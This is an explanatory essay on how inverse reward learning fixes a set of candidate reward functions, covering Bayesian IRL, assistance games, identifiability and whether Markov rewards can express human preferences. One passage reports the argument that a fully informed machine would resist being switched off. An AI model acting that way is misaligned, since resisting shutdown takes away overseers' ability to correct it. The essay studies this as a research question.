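# Fixed sets of candidate reward functions in inverse reward learning: justification, psychological standing and origin

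## What does it mean to learn a person's goals from a fixed set of candidates?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods, mostly from machine learning, for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a helicopter pilot, a taxi driver or a mouse in a maze. The methods produce a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, chosen so that the agent's behaviour looks like an attempt to collect a large total. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998, though control theorists had studied a close relative, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s. Most of the methods start with a set of reward functions the agent might have and use behaviour only to choose among them.

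### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it by five parts: a set S of states, or situations the agent can be in; a set A of actions; a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts; a reward function R; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

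Suppose a person is in a kitchen. The state records where she stands and what is in her cup, and her actions are walking, pouring and drinking. Drinking tea earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, tea that is two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to her now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected total of discounted rewards. Q*(s, a) is the total she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Walking towards the kettle earns nothing itself, but its Q* is high because it leads to tea. Observers need Q* because most of the actions they see earn nothing themselves and are only steps towards a reward.

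Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the states, the actions, usually the transition function, and a record of what a person did, and looks for the reward function that best explains the record. Learning the goal has an advantage over copying the behaviour: if someone moves the kettle, a record of the person's footsteps is of little use, but the goal of having tea still applies. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and that set is large enough to be a problem in itself.

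### Tea, coffee and Bayes' rule

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search for one reward function into a calculation of probabilities over many. Their method needs a hypothesis space, written Θ, which is the set of candidate reward functions that the learner treats as possible; one candidate is θ. It needs a prior, P(θ), the probability that the learner gives each candidate before it sees any behaviour. And it needs a behaviour model, which gives the probability of each action if θ were the person's reward function. Bayes' rule then combines them after the person takes an action a:

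P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / (the sum of the same product over every candidate in Θ)

For the behaviour model most authors assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often but not always:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × value of a under θ) / (the sum of the same exponential over every available action)

In a problem with several steps, the value is Q*. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

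Now let Θ hold two candidates. Candidate A assigns a reward of 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, and candidate B does the reverse. Suppose β = 1 and each candidate has a prior of 0.5. The person is offered one cup of each and takes the tea. The probability of that choice is e/(e + 1) = 2.718/3.718, about 0.73, under A and about 0.27 under B. The equal priors cancel, so the learner now gives A a probability of 0.73. If she takes tea three times running, the two likelihoods are 0.73³ ≈ 0.39 and 0.27³ ≈ 0.02, and the probability of A rises to about 0.95. In general, the odds of A against B are exp(β × (teas minus coffees)). With β = 3, a single choice of tea would have raised the probability of A to about 0.95, and with β = 0 it would stay at 0.5 however many choices the learner saw.

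Because β multiplies the values, a steady person who mildly likes tea makes the same choices as an erratic person who strongly likes it. Researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming they know β, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) do in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A third candidate, C, values the nearer cup at 1 and the farther cup at 0. Suppose the two drinks swap places between visits, and the person takes the nearer cup on all ten visits, which gives five teas and five coffees. A learner that has only A and B still assigns 0.5 to each. The ten choices are e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under C as under A or B, so a learner that gave C a prior of only 0.01 and split the rest evenly between A and B would now assign C a probability of 0.60. If C had a prior of zero, which is equivalent to leaving it out of Θ, its probability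 would stay at zero however many more visits followed, because each update multiplies the previous probability.

The result about C does not depend on the Boltzmann formula, because any behaviour model, however accurate, leaves a zero prior at zero. The formula has some support. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of an agent that settles for a nearly optimal option on average. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another derivation, in which the agent starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding the best action, and also points to uses of the model in explaining how people bet. The formula also has odd consequences. If a second, identical cup of coffee is put on the table, the probability of taking tea under candidate A falls from 0.73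 to e/(e + 2), about 0.58, though tea is no less attractive than before. Users of the model have to treat equivalent actions as one to avoid this.

Jeon and colleagues extend the same method from choices between cups to comparisons, physical corrections and switching a robot off. If a person switches the robot off when she could have done nothing, the learner raises the probability of reward functions on which stopping is better than carrying on. The learner has to guess which options she was choosing between, and this guess can also be wrong. When Θ is continuous, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples with a random walk over reward functions, which needs only the ratio of two candidates' probabilities at each step. None of these methods adds a candidate from outside Θ.

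### The assistance game

In all of the above, the learner only watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this. A robot that infers from someone's mornings that they want coffee, and adopts the inferred reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. And people who know that a robot is learning from them may do better to teach it, for instance by showing it where the spare coffee is, than to act efficiently.

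Their answer was a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, which later authors call an assistance game. Formally it is a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are as before, except that T now depends on both players' actions. Each player has its own set of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The game starts with a draw from P₀, a joint probability distribution over the starting state s₀ and the human's reward parameter θ. Only the human sees θ, but from then on both players see the state and each other's actions. Because the robot receives the same reward as the human, it benefits from learning θ.

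Both players also know P₀. This is a strong assumption, since a real householder is unlikely to know her robot's prior. In the model, knowing P₀ lets her predict how each of her actions will change the robot's belief, and so choose actions that inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This makes the problem far easier than most games of its kind. It also means that a distribution over Θ is all the robot needs to retain about the person, provided Θ and P₀ are right.

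Even when the right goal is among the candidates, a low prior can keep the robot from learning it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks, where the human wants one of two Tetris shapes. Partway through, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top equally well. If the robot gives the right shape probability b, seeing her place a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes she is. When b starts below one third, the result stays below one half, and the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever she does. They show that a robot can exceed this limit if it expects her to choose moves for how much they reveal about her goal.

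A fixed set can be very large. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistance game in Minecraft, where θ is the house that the player has in mind. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, and the assistant reduced the number of actions that real players needed. The person's preferences can also change while the set stays fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from one round to the next, but every value comes from the same finite set of N preferences.

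### What exactly is fixed

Papers often specify Θ and P(θ) in a line or two that usually contains three decisions worth distinguishing.

One restriction on the set is what a reward may depend on. Arora and Doshi list the common options: the state alone, the state and the action, or the state, the action and the resulting state. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend on the state alone, because typical data carry little information about the value of actions and they wanted to avoid overfitting. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) takes Θ to be the set of all reward functions on states. Even this set leaves out the goals of someone who cares how an outcome came about as well as what it was, unless the designer has included the manner in the state. Similarly, if the state in the tea drinker's case records which drink is in which cup but not how far away each cup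 is, the designer cannot write candidate C as a function of the state.

Another decision is the form of the function. The commonest form is a weighted sum of features, a feature being a measurable aspect of a situation:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here each φ is a feature that the designer supplies and each w is a weight that the learner finds. In an early and well-known application, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features. For the cups, let φ₁ be 1 for tea and φ₂ be 1 for the nearer cup. The weights (1, 0) then give candidate A and (0, 1) give candidate C, while a tea lover who dislikes walking has positive weights on both features. No pair of weights fits a person who enjoys tea only when it is near and otherwise does not care what she drinks, even though the features cover both tea and nearness. To include her, the designer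 must add a third feature for "tea and near".

The last decision is which prior to use. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner has no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably matter little, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends when a few goal states are valuable. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which has no explicit prior, gives the same answer as their own method with a Laplacian prior, if the learner knows the complete optimal policy and picks the single most probable candidate.

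*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) makes all three decisions within a few lines. Rewards depend on features of the state, the form is a weighted sum, and the prior on the weights is a Dirichlet process, which lets the number of distinct kinds of demonstrator grow with the data. This prior is about as flexible as a prior gets and rules out no set of weights, but every kind of demonstrator the method can find weighs the same features. A more flexible prior cannot recover rewards that the features and the form exclude.

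Neural networks loosen the second decision more than the others. Arora and Doshi describe a method that replaces the weighted sum with a network, which removes the need for hand-written features but requires many more parameters and more data. The candidates, which nobody lists, are all the functions the network can compute as its parameters vary. The designer therefore still fixes a class of functions by choosing the architecture, and fixes what the reward may depend on by choosing the inputs. For example, a network that receives only the names of the drinks cannot learn that she takes the nearer cup. Training often returns one best-fitting function instead of a distribution, in which case the prior is implicit in the architecture and the training procedure.

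Critics sometimes describe the restriction more narrowly than this. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) says that Bayesian approaches to goal inference typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, which is a fair description of practice. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object that standard assistance games require the designer to enumerate the possible goals in advance. "Enumerate" is too strong for a continuous Θ or a neural network, but in all these methods someone limits the possible goals before the person has done anything.

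Ma and colleagues give the example of a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" only after the assistant asks. A designer who fixed the set of candidate reward functions, Θ, before that conversation might well have left out her final goal, which raises the question of what could justify fixing the set then, or at all. A separate question is whether Θ is also a claim about the shopper's psychology, namely that she had one of these reward functions all along and the dialogue merely revealed it. An engineer can use the set as a convenient device and deny that claim. Whatever the set's status, its content has a source. Either somebody chose to include dairy as a feature, or its inclusion followed from a dataset or a network's architecture.

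## Why fix the candidates before seeing any behaviour?

Most arguments for a fixed hypothesis space Θ support the claim that a learner must fix some set of candidate reward functions before it can learn anything. It is easy to mistake them for arguments that a designer is right to fix a particular set, such as one with no candidate for a shopper who avoids dairy.

### Behaviour leaves too many answers open

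The oldest defence starts from a theorem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that the reward depends on the state alone, and that the observer already knows the person's entire policy. Relabel the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ everywhere. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let Pₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, with P₁ the table for a₁. The value V of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a and in every state,

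(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The action she takes must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. The reward of the current state doesn't affect this comparison because she receives it whichever action she takes. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the derivation.

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds. The all-zero reward function therefore fits every policy, since a person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Many less trivial reward functions also fit. Take a kitchen with two places, the kettle and the door, and a person who can go to either from either and always goes to the kettle. The condition then reduces to R(kettle) ≥ R(door). Even though the observer knows everything she would ever do, half of all possible reward pairs still fit, including pairs where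 she dislikes both places but dislikes the door more.

Rewards that depend on the move as well as the state are ambiguous in another way. Suppose we assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward whenever she moves from s to s′. This is called potential-based reward shaping. The amount added for entering a state cancels, after discounting, with the amount subtracted for leaving it, so over a whole life the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the state she started in. No policy can change s₀, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the kettle and 0 elsewhere. Going to the kettle adds 9, and walking away on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9. Someone who likes arriving at the kettle and dislikes leaving it by these amounts will behave exactly like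 someone who has neither feeling. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping terms are the only additions to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, as Skalse (2025) recounts in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Even infinite data of one kind can leave several reward functions that fit equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where they worked out which reward functions remain possible given each of several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories.

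How much this matters depends on what the learner will do next. Skalse shows that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, all the reward functions that fit her complete behaviour rank policies in the same order, because how often she makes each error shows how much she minds it. (If she never errs, the functions that fit can rank policies very differently.) A robot that stays in the kitchen where it learned can then use any of them. But suppose it settled on the version that rewards reaching the kettle, and somebody lowers its discount factor to 0.5. Arriving at the kettle still earns 9, but the penalty for leaving is now only 5 after discounting, so going to the kettle and back without making tea is worth 4, more than a cup of tea.

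New transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose pouring from a kettle causes a spill one time in ten. A person who loses 10 points per spill and a person who loses 1 point per pour both lose 1 point per pour on average, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them use that kettle. With a kettle that never spills, only the second person still loses points by pouring. Skalse proves that, for a wide range of behaviour models, every reward function has a counterpart that fits the same behaviour but differs substantially once the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

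Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the reward functions that fit, picking one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a single answer, but any such rule returns the same answer for two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. Skalse proves that this answer can be adequate for both only if the difference between them did not matter. Assuming that the person's reward function belongs to a smaller set mostly fails too if the learner may still answer from outside that set, because it can still pick a different reward function that leads to the same behaviour. Fixing Θ helps because it both assumes that the true reward function is in the smaller set and requires the learner to choose from that set. Removing candidates in this way cannot increase ambiguity, since it never creates a new rival. In the kitchen with the spills, a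 designer who lets rewards depend on the state and the action, but not on what happens next, rules out the person who hates spills and keeps the one who hates pouring.

That example also shows the limit of the defence. The restricted learner will conclude that she dislikes pouring, but it would conclude the same, just as firmly, about someone who pours happily and hates mess. A set with one candidate leaves no ambiguity, even if that candidate is wrong. Reducing ambiguity is a reason to fix some set, but it supports a particular set only if there is separate reason to believe that the person's reward function is in it.

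Very mild restrictions might need no such reason, but they do not achieve enough. One such restriction excludes the all-zero function by requiring every candidate to have a fixed overall size. One candidate could be a faint liking for tea plus a large shaping term, and another an equally faint dislike of tea plus the same term. Both have the required size and they rank policies in opposite orders, but as the preference gets fainter, the behaviour they produce becomes as similar as one likes. Skalse proves that this happens under any behaviour model in which small changes in reward make small changes in behaviour.

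The main alternative to a smaller set is more varied data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a person whose choices are noisy in a way close to Boltzmann's. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine her reward function up to a constant. One example would be watching the same person with the kettle that never spills. Varied data is probably the better remedy where it is available, although she has to keep the same reward function throughout. But the analysis lets rewards depend only on the state and the action, as Skalse notes, so it also restricts the set of candidates.

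### What a weighted sum of features buys

A learner may not need to identify the reward function. If it only has to drive as well as the person it watched, on the same kind of road, any reward function that makes it drive that well will do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method based on this idea. Its example is highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, keeping away from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng write that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the trade-off.

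Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's expected total reward is then w·μ, where w is the list of weights and μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner finds a policy whose μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected total reward is within ε of the expert's for every permitted w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true one. The method starts with a random policy. It finds the weights for which the expert outperforms all the policies collected so far by the widest margin, adds the best policy for those weights to the collection, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies then performs about as well as the expert.

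The learner has to estimate the expert's μ from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear in the formula. One of their test worlds was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 blocks with one feature for each block. If the learner may fall short by a tenth of the largest possible total and has to succeed 95% of the time, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features. With a separate feature for each of the 16,384 cells it gives about 44 million. These are guarantees for the worst case and far fewer demonstrations may do in practice, but the comparison indicates what the restriction is worth. It supplies an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that allow a learner to generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not. If the reward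 of each cell had nothing to do with the reward of any other, watching someone in one corner of the grid would tell a learner nothing about the rest.

The features do not have to be exactly right, either. If some weighted sum of them is within a given amount of the true reward in every state, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to that amount. For the drinker who enjoys tea only when it is near, the closest weights are 1/3 for tea and 1/3 for nearness, which give a reward within 1/3 of the true one in every state. This bound is reassuring when the features cover nearly everything a person cares about. If the designer of a driving system left out the feature that records collisions, the bound would still hold but would be too loose to guarantee much.

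These results do not specify which features the designer should choose. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that drivers perhaps maximise their personal happiness, and that the practical difficulty is to express happiness as a function of the state.

The set of weighted sums is infinite, so a set does not have to be small to be learnable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' results on a repeated assistance game with N possible preferences suggest the same for finite sets. They measure regret, which is how far the players' total reward after T rounds falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can do well against a higher fraction. Their algorithms for the two players keep regret to about the order of T^(3/4), or √T if the players agree on a code beforehand, so the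 average regret per round goes to zero.

Neither regret bound contains N. Both depend on the number of rounds and the numbers of actions, because the assistant never tries to work out her preference. For each action she can take, it runs a separate learning procedure to find which responses earn the most. The running time does depend on N, growing as a polynomial. The number of possible pairs of policies also grows with N, and is about 30 billion with ten preferences and five actions per player, so the algorithms have to avoid trying them all.

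A large set still has drawbacks. Suppose the assistant has to guess which of ten equally common preferences the person has, and she can send it one of five signals. The best possible pair of policies succeeds half the time. With a hundred preferences, it succeeds one time in twenty, so the players can have low regret while the assistant is nearly useless. The assistant also receives the true reward after every round, which a household robot would not, and the person has to follow her own algorithm.

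### The cost of planning for every candidate

A more practical reason to keep Θ manageable is computation. If the person plans ahead, the learner must solve a planning problem for every term of the sum in Bayes' rule, each time for a reward function the person may well not have. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar inner loop as common in IRL, where the algorithm computes a nearly optimal policy for a hypothesised reward function and then compares that policy with the demonstrations. How far ahead the algorithm plans affects both the accuracy of the estimate and the amount of computation.

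If planning for one candidate takes a second, planning for twenty takes twenty seconds. Ten features whose weights can each take ten values make 10¹⁰ candidates, and planning for all of them would take more than 300 years. Random sampling, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method, avoids summing over all the candidates but still requires planning for those the sampler visits.

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless handled a far larger set of possible houses. Because a house is made of blocks, the assistant can estimate what belongs in each place without comparing whole houses. Computational limits are therefore a reason to choose sets with a structure that an algorithm can exploit, and these can be enormous, but they give no reason to think that a person's wants have the same structure.

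### Before the behaviour or after it

A designer should fix the candidate reward functions before she sees any behaviour, because if she writes them afterwards she can always include one that fits what she saw.

In the earlier example, a person took the nearer cup on ten visits, and candidate C values nearness. After the tenth visit, an observer could propose candidate D, on which the person wanted tea or coffee on each visit in exactly the order she took them, and almost always chose accordingly. D gives the ten choices a probability of nearly 1, while C gives them 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.04. If the observer gives C and D the same prior, the odds are about 23 to 1 in favour of D, although D predicts nothing about the eleventh visit. A designer who wrote the prior before the visits could not have known which order would occur, so she would have needed a candidate for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible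 orders. If those candidates equally shared a total prior the same as C's, the odds would be about 45 to 1 in favour of C over D.

This is a reason to commit to a prior early, whether the set is large or small. It does not rule out adding candidates later, but a candidate added later should get no more prior probability than it would have had at the start, alongside all the alternatives that would have seemed equally plausible then.

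### Leaving nothing out

If any short list may omit what someone wants, a designer could try to omit nothing. In Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. These preferences range over whole future lives, including everything a person might care about. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, reports that Russell's way to avoid omissions is never to give any hypothesis a probability of zero. The machine's prior could expand, starting with fairly simple hypotheses and adding more complicated ones when the simple ones explained the behaviour badly. As a last resort, the machine would use something like the universal prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and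 gives longer programs less probability.

Daniel Dewey had made a related proposal in 2011. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions, which serve as candidate reward functions but score whole histories. It weights each function by its probability given the agent's experience and chooses the action with the highest weighted average score. The formula works for any pool and weights, and the designer has to supply both.

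A broader set of candidates need not require much more data, as long as the candidates disagree about what the person will do. Suppose that the right candidate needs a program 100 bits longer than its rival's, so that the universal prior makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and that the two differ as the tea and coffee candidates did, with β = 1. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the right candidate by about 1.6 on average, so about 150 choices make up the deficit. If two candidates agree about every choice she will ever face, no number of choices can distinguish them, and a broader set contains more such pairs. Computation is a harder problem than data. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, and every approximation has to plan for hypotheses about entire lives. Shah thinks that an expandable prior could work in principle but doubts that it is feasible to compute, and he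 does not see how it would handle preferences that change over time.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks the approach misses the main problem. He argues that specifying an update rule that converges on a desirable goal only restates the problem of specifying a desirable goal, and that the machine's uncertainty along the way is a distraction. He points to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. But once it has learned all it can, it maximises an average over the remaining candidates, which amounts to a fixed objective and gives it the usual reasons to resist being switched off.

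Ngo is right in a strict sense, because a designer who chooses Θ, the prior and the behaviour model determines what the machine will conclude from every possible record of behaviour. But a rule can be much easier to specify than its results. Someone can build a weighing scale without knowing what anybody weighs, and the learner with the tea and coffee candidates likewise works for both kinds of drinker. The prior need not be accurate either, where behaviour can correct it. After twenty teas in a row, a learner that began by giving the tea candidate a probability of 0.1 and one that began at 0.9 are both nearly certain of it.

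Shah gives Yudkowsky a similar answer. Once a machine with correct beliefs had nothing left to learn, it would know that people like to be happy and do not like to be killed, and acting on those beliefs should go well. Yudkowsky's argument worries Shah only if nobody can specify even a reasonable prior over reward functions, which he calls "quite a strong claim". He accepts that deference could also fail if the machine has the wrong behaviour model, because it might then mistake a person's errors for her goals.

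These replies work for candidates that can be distinguished by behaviour. But if two candidates fit all behaviour equally well, evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities. If the designer's prior makes it three times as probable that the person hates pouring as that the person hates spills, the ratio will still be three to one after ten thousand cups. Ngo's objection still fully applies to choices that depend on such a difference, because the designer's prior decides them however broad the set of candidates is.

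A defender of a narrower set can make a weaker claim than Russell's. Skalse points out that the set need not be certain to contain the person's reward function. If it contains that function with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner picks from the set whenever something in it fits, then any guarantees that hold on the set also hold for the person with probability at least 1 − δ. His examples are the set of all simple reward functions and the set of all sparse ones, which are zero almost everywhere. A designer who relies on either set needs evidence that what people want usually takes that form.

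## Can a reward function express anything a person might want?

A designer who has no evidence about which reward functions people usually have could let Θ be the set of all reward functions. If a reward function can express anything a person might want, that set must contain that person's. The main argument that reward functions are this expressive starts from a theorem in economics, and whether it works depends on how much of the past a reward may take into account.

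### From preferences to rewards

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's preferences between lotteries can be summed up by a single number for each outcome. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so a guaranteed tea is a lottery, and so is a coin toss between tea and water. They found four conditions, or axioms, under which this is possible.

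Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, she likes tea at least as much as water. Independence requires that if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to the same toss between coffee and water, whatever the coin's bias. Continuity requires that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, there is some gamble between tea and water that she finds exactly as good as getting coffee for certain.

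Her preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The break-even point determines these numbers. If u is 0 for water and 1 for tea, and she is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, then u is 0.7 for coffee. Only the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary.

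A utility function can score whole lives, whereas a reward function scores one step at a time and the scores add up. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that scoring step by step is always enough. According to his reward hypothesis, we can understand any goal or purpose as an attempt to make one expected total as large as possible, the total of a number called reward that the agent receives along the way.

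Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for a reward function to express them. The outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. If her preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, the reward for taking step t after history h can be defined as u(h followed by t) − u(h), where u is her utility function. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. But each reward may depend on everything that came before, so the reward for drinking tea today could depend on everything she has ever drunk. Most IRL methods instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

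To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two ways for things to go on, and let t be a step that comes before either of them, such as ten minutes in a queue. The axiom requires that

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. They write the condition without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. If γ(t) = 1, for example, she must not mind whether a coin toss gives her "A after the queue, or B at once" or "B after the queue, or A at once". Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r and some discount γ(t) reproduce them, with u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

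So an earlier step can weaken her preference between tea and coffee but cannot reverse it. The discount can also vary from step to step, though IRL normally adds the restriction that it is constant. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a similar theorem to warn that a reward function may describe an agent's preferences badly unless those preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

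Researchers sometimes assume that a suitable reward function exists instead of deriving it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), for example, explicitly takes this as an axiom in order to focus on other matters.

### One tea and one coffee

Ordinary wants can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a person has a drink every morning and another every afternoon. She wants one to be tea and the other coffee, in either order.

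This is a version of the "exclusive or" task that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) present in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using two abstract states and two actions. There are four fixed routines, two of which she accepts. Let M(tea) and M(coffee) be the rewards for a morning drink, and N(tea) and N(coffee) those for an afternoon drink. Counting from the morning, one day's discounted reward is:

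- tea then coffee: M(tea) + γN(coffee)
- coffee then tea: M(coffee) + γN(tea)
- tea twice: M(tea) + γN(tea)
- coffee twice: M(coffee) + γN(coffee)

Repeating the routine forever multiplies all four scores by the same factor. The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two, so the acceptable routines cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards and the discount factor. If the acceptable routines tie for best, the unacceptable ones must tie with them. A designer could reward tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, but then coffee followed by tea, which she likes just as much, would come last.

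The preference breaks the fifth axiom because the morning's drink reverses her ranking of the afternoon drinks. A reward function can still express it if the afternoon state records what she drank that morning, by giving a reward of 1 for a different drink. Abel and colleagues take the states as given, and point out that rewards based on history raise the question of whether the states must change too. In IRL, whoever decides what the state records would have to suspect beforehand that she likes variety.

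Such cases are not rare, at least in small worlds. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a designer would meet the problem.

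### Limits, risks and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine kinds of goals that people plainly have. They count a reward function as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly. This is stricter than requiring only that the best policy rank first. They use the stricter test because a machine in a complicated world will seldom find the best policy and has to choose well among the rest.

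Skalse and Abate first prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies as a person with several objectives does only if her ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a robot has one cup of tea to give to Ann or Ben, and its owner judges each plan by whichever of the two does worse on average. Giving the tea to either scores 0 and tossing a coin scores ½, so she prefers the coin. With a reward of w₁ for serving Ann and w₂ for serving Ben, the coin earns (w₁ + w₂)/2 on average, which is never more than the larger of w₁ and w₂, so it cannot rank above both other plans. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward also cannot represent someone who puts safety strictly first and uses speed to break ties, or someone who maximises speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

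Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that such people break the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues show that minimum requirements break them. Suppose a taxi firm wants its taxis to save as much time as possible while keeping their average safety score at 0 or above. Plan A saves 2 minutes and scores 0. Plan B saves 10 minutes and scores −1, so the firm prefers A. If the firm mixes each plan half and half with plan C, which saves no time and scores +1, the mixture with A saves 1 minute on average and the mixture with B saves 5. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the firm now prefers the one with B, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids.

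It is disputed whether the reversal is a mistake, but the reply does not help an observer much. Bowling and colleagues set aside the psychological evidence of human irrationality because they distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour people produce in pursuing it, and they presume that people can express their goals rationally. An observer trying to learn what the firm's manager wants has to deal with the manager as he is, and the manager may well have a minimum requirement in mind.

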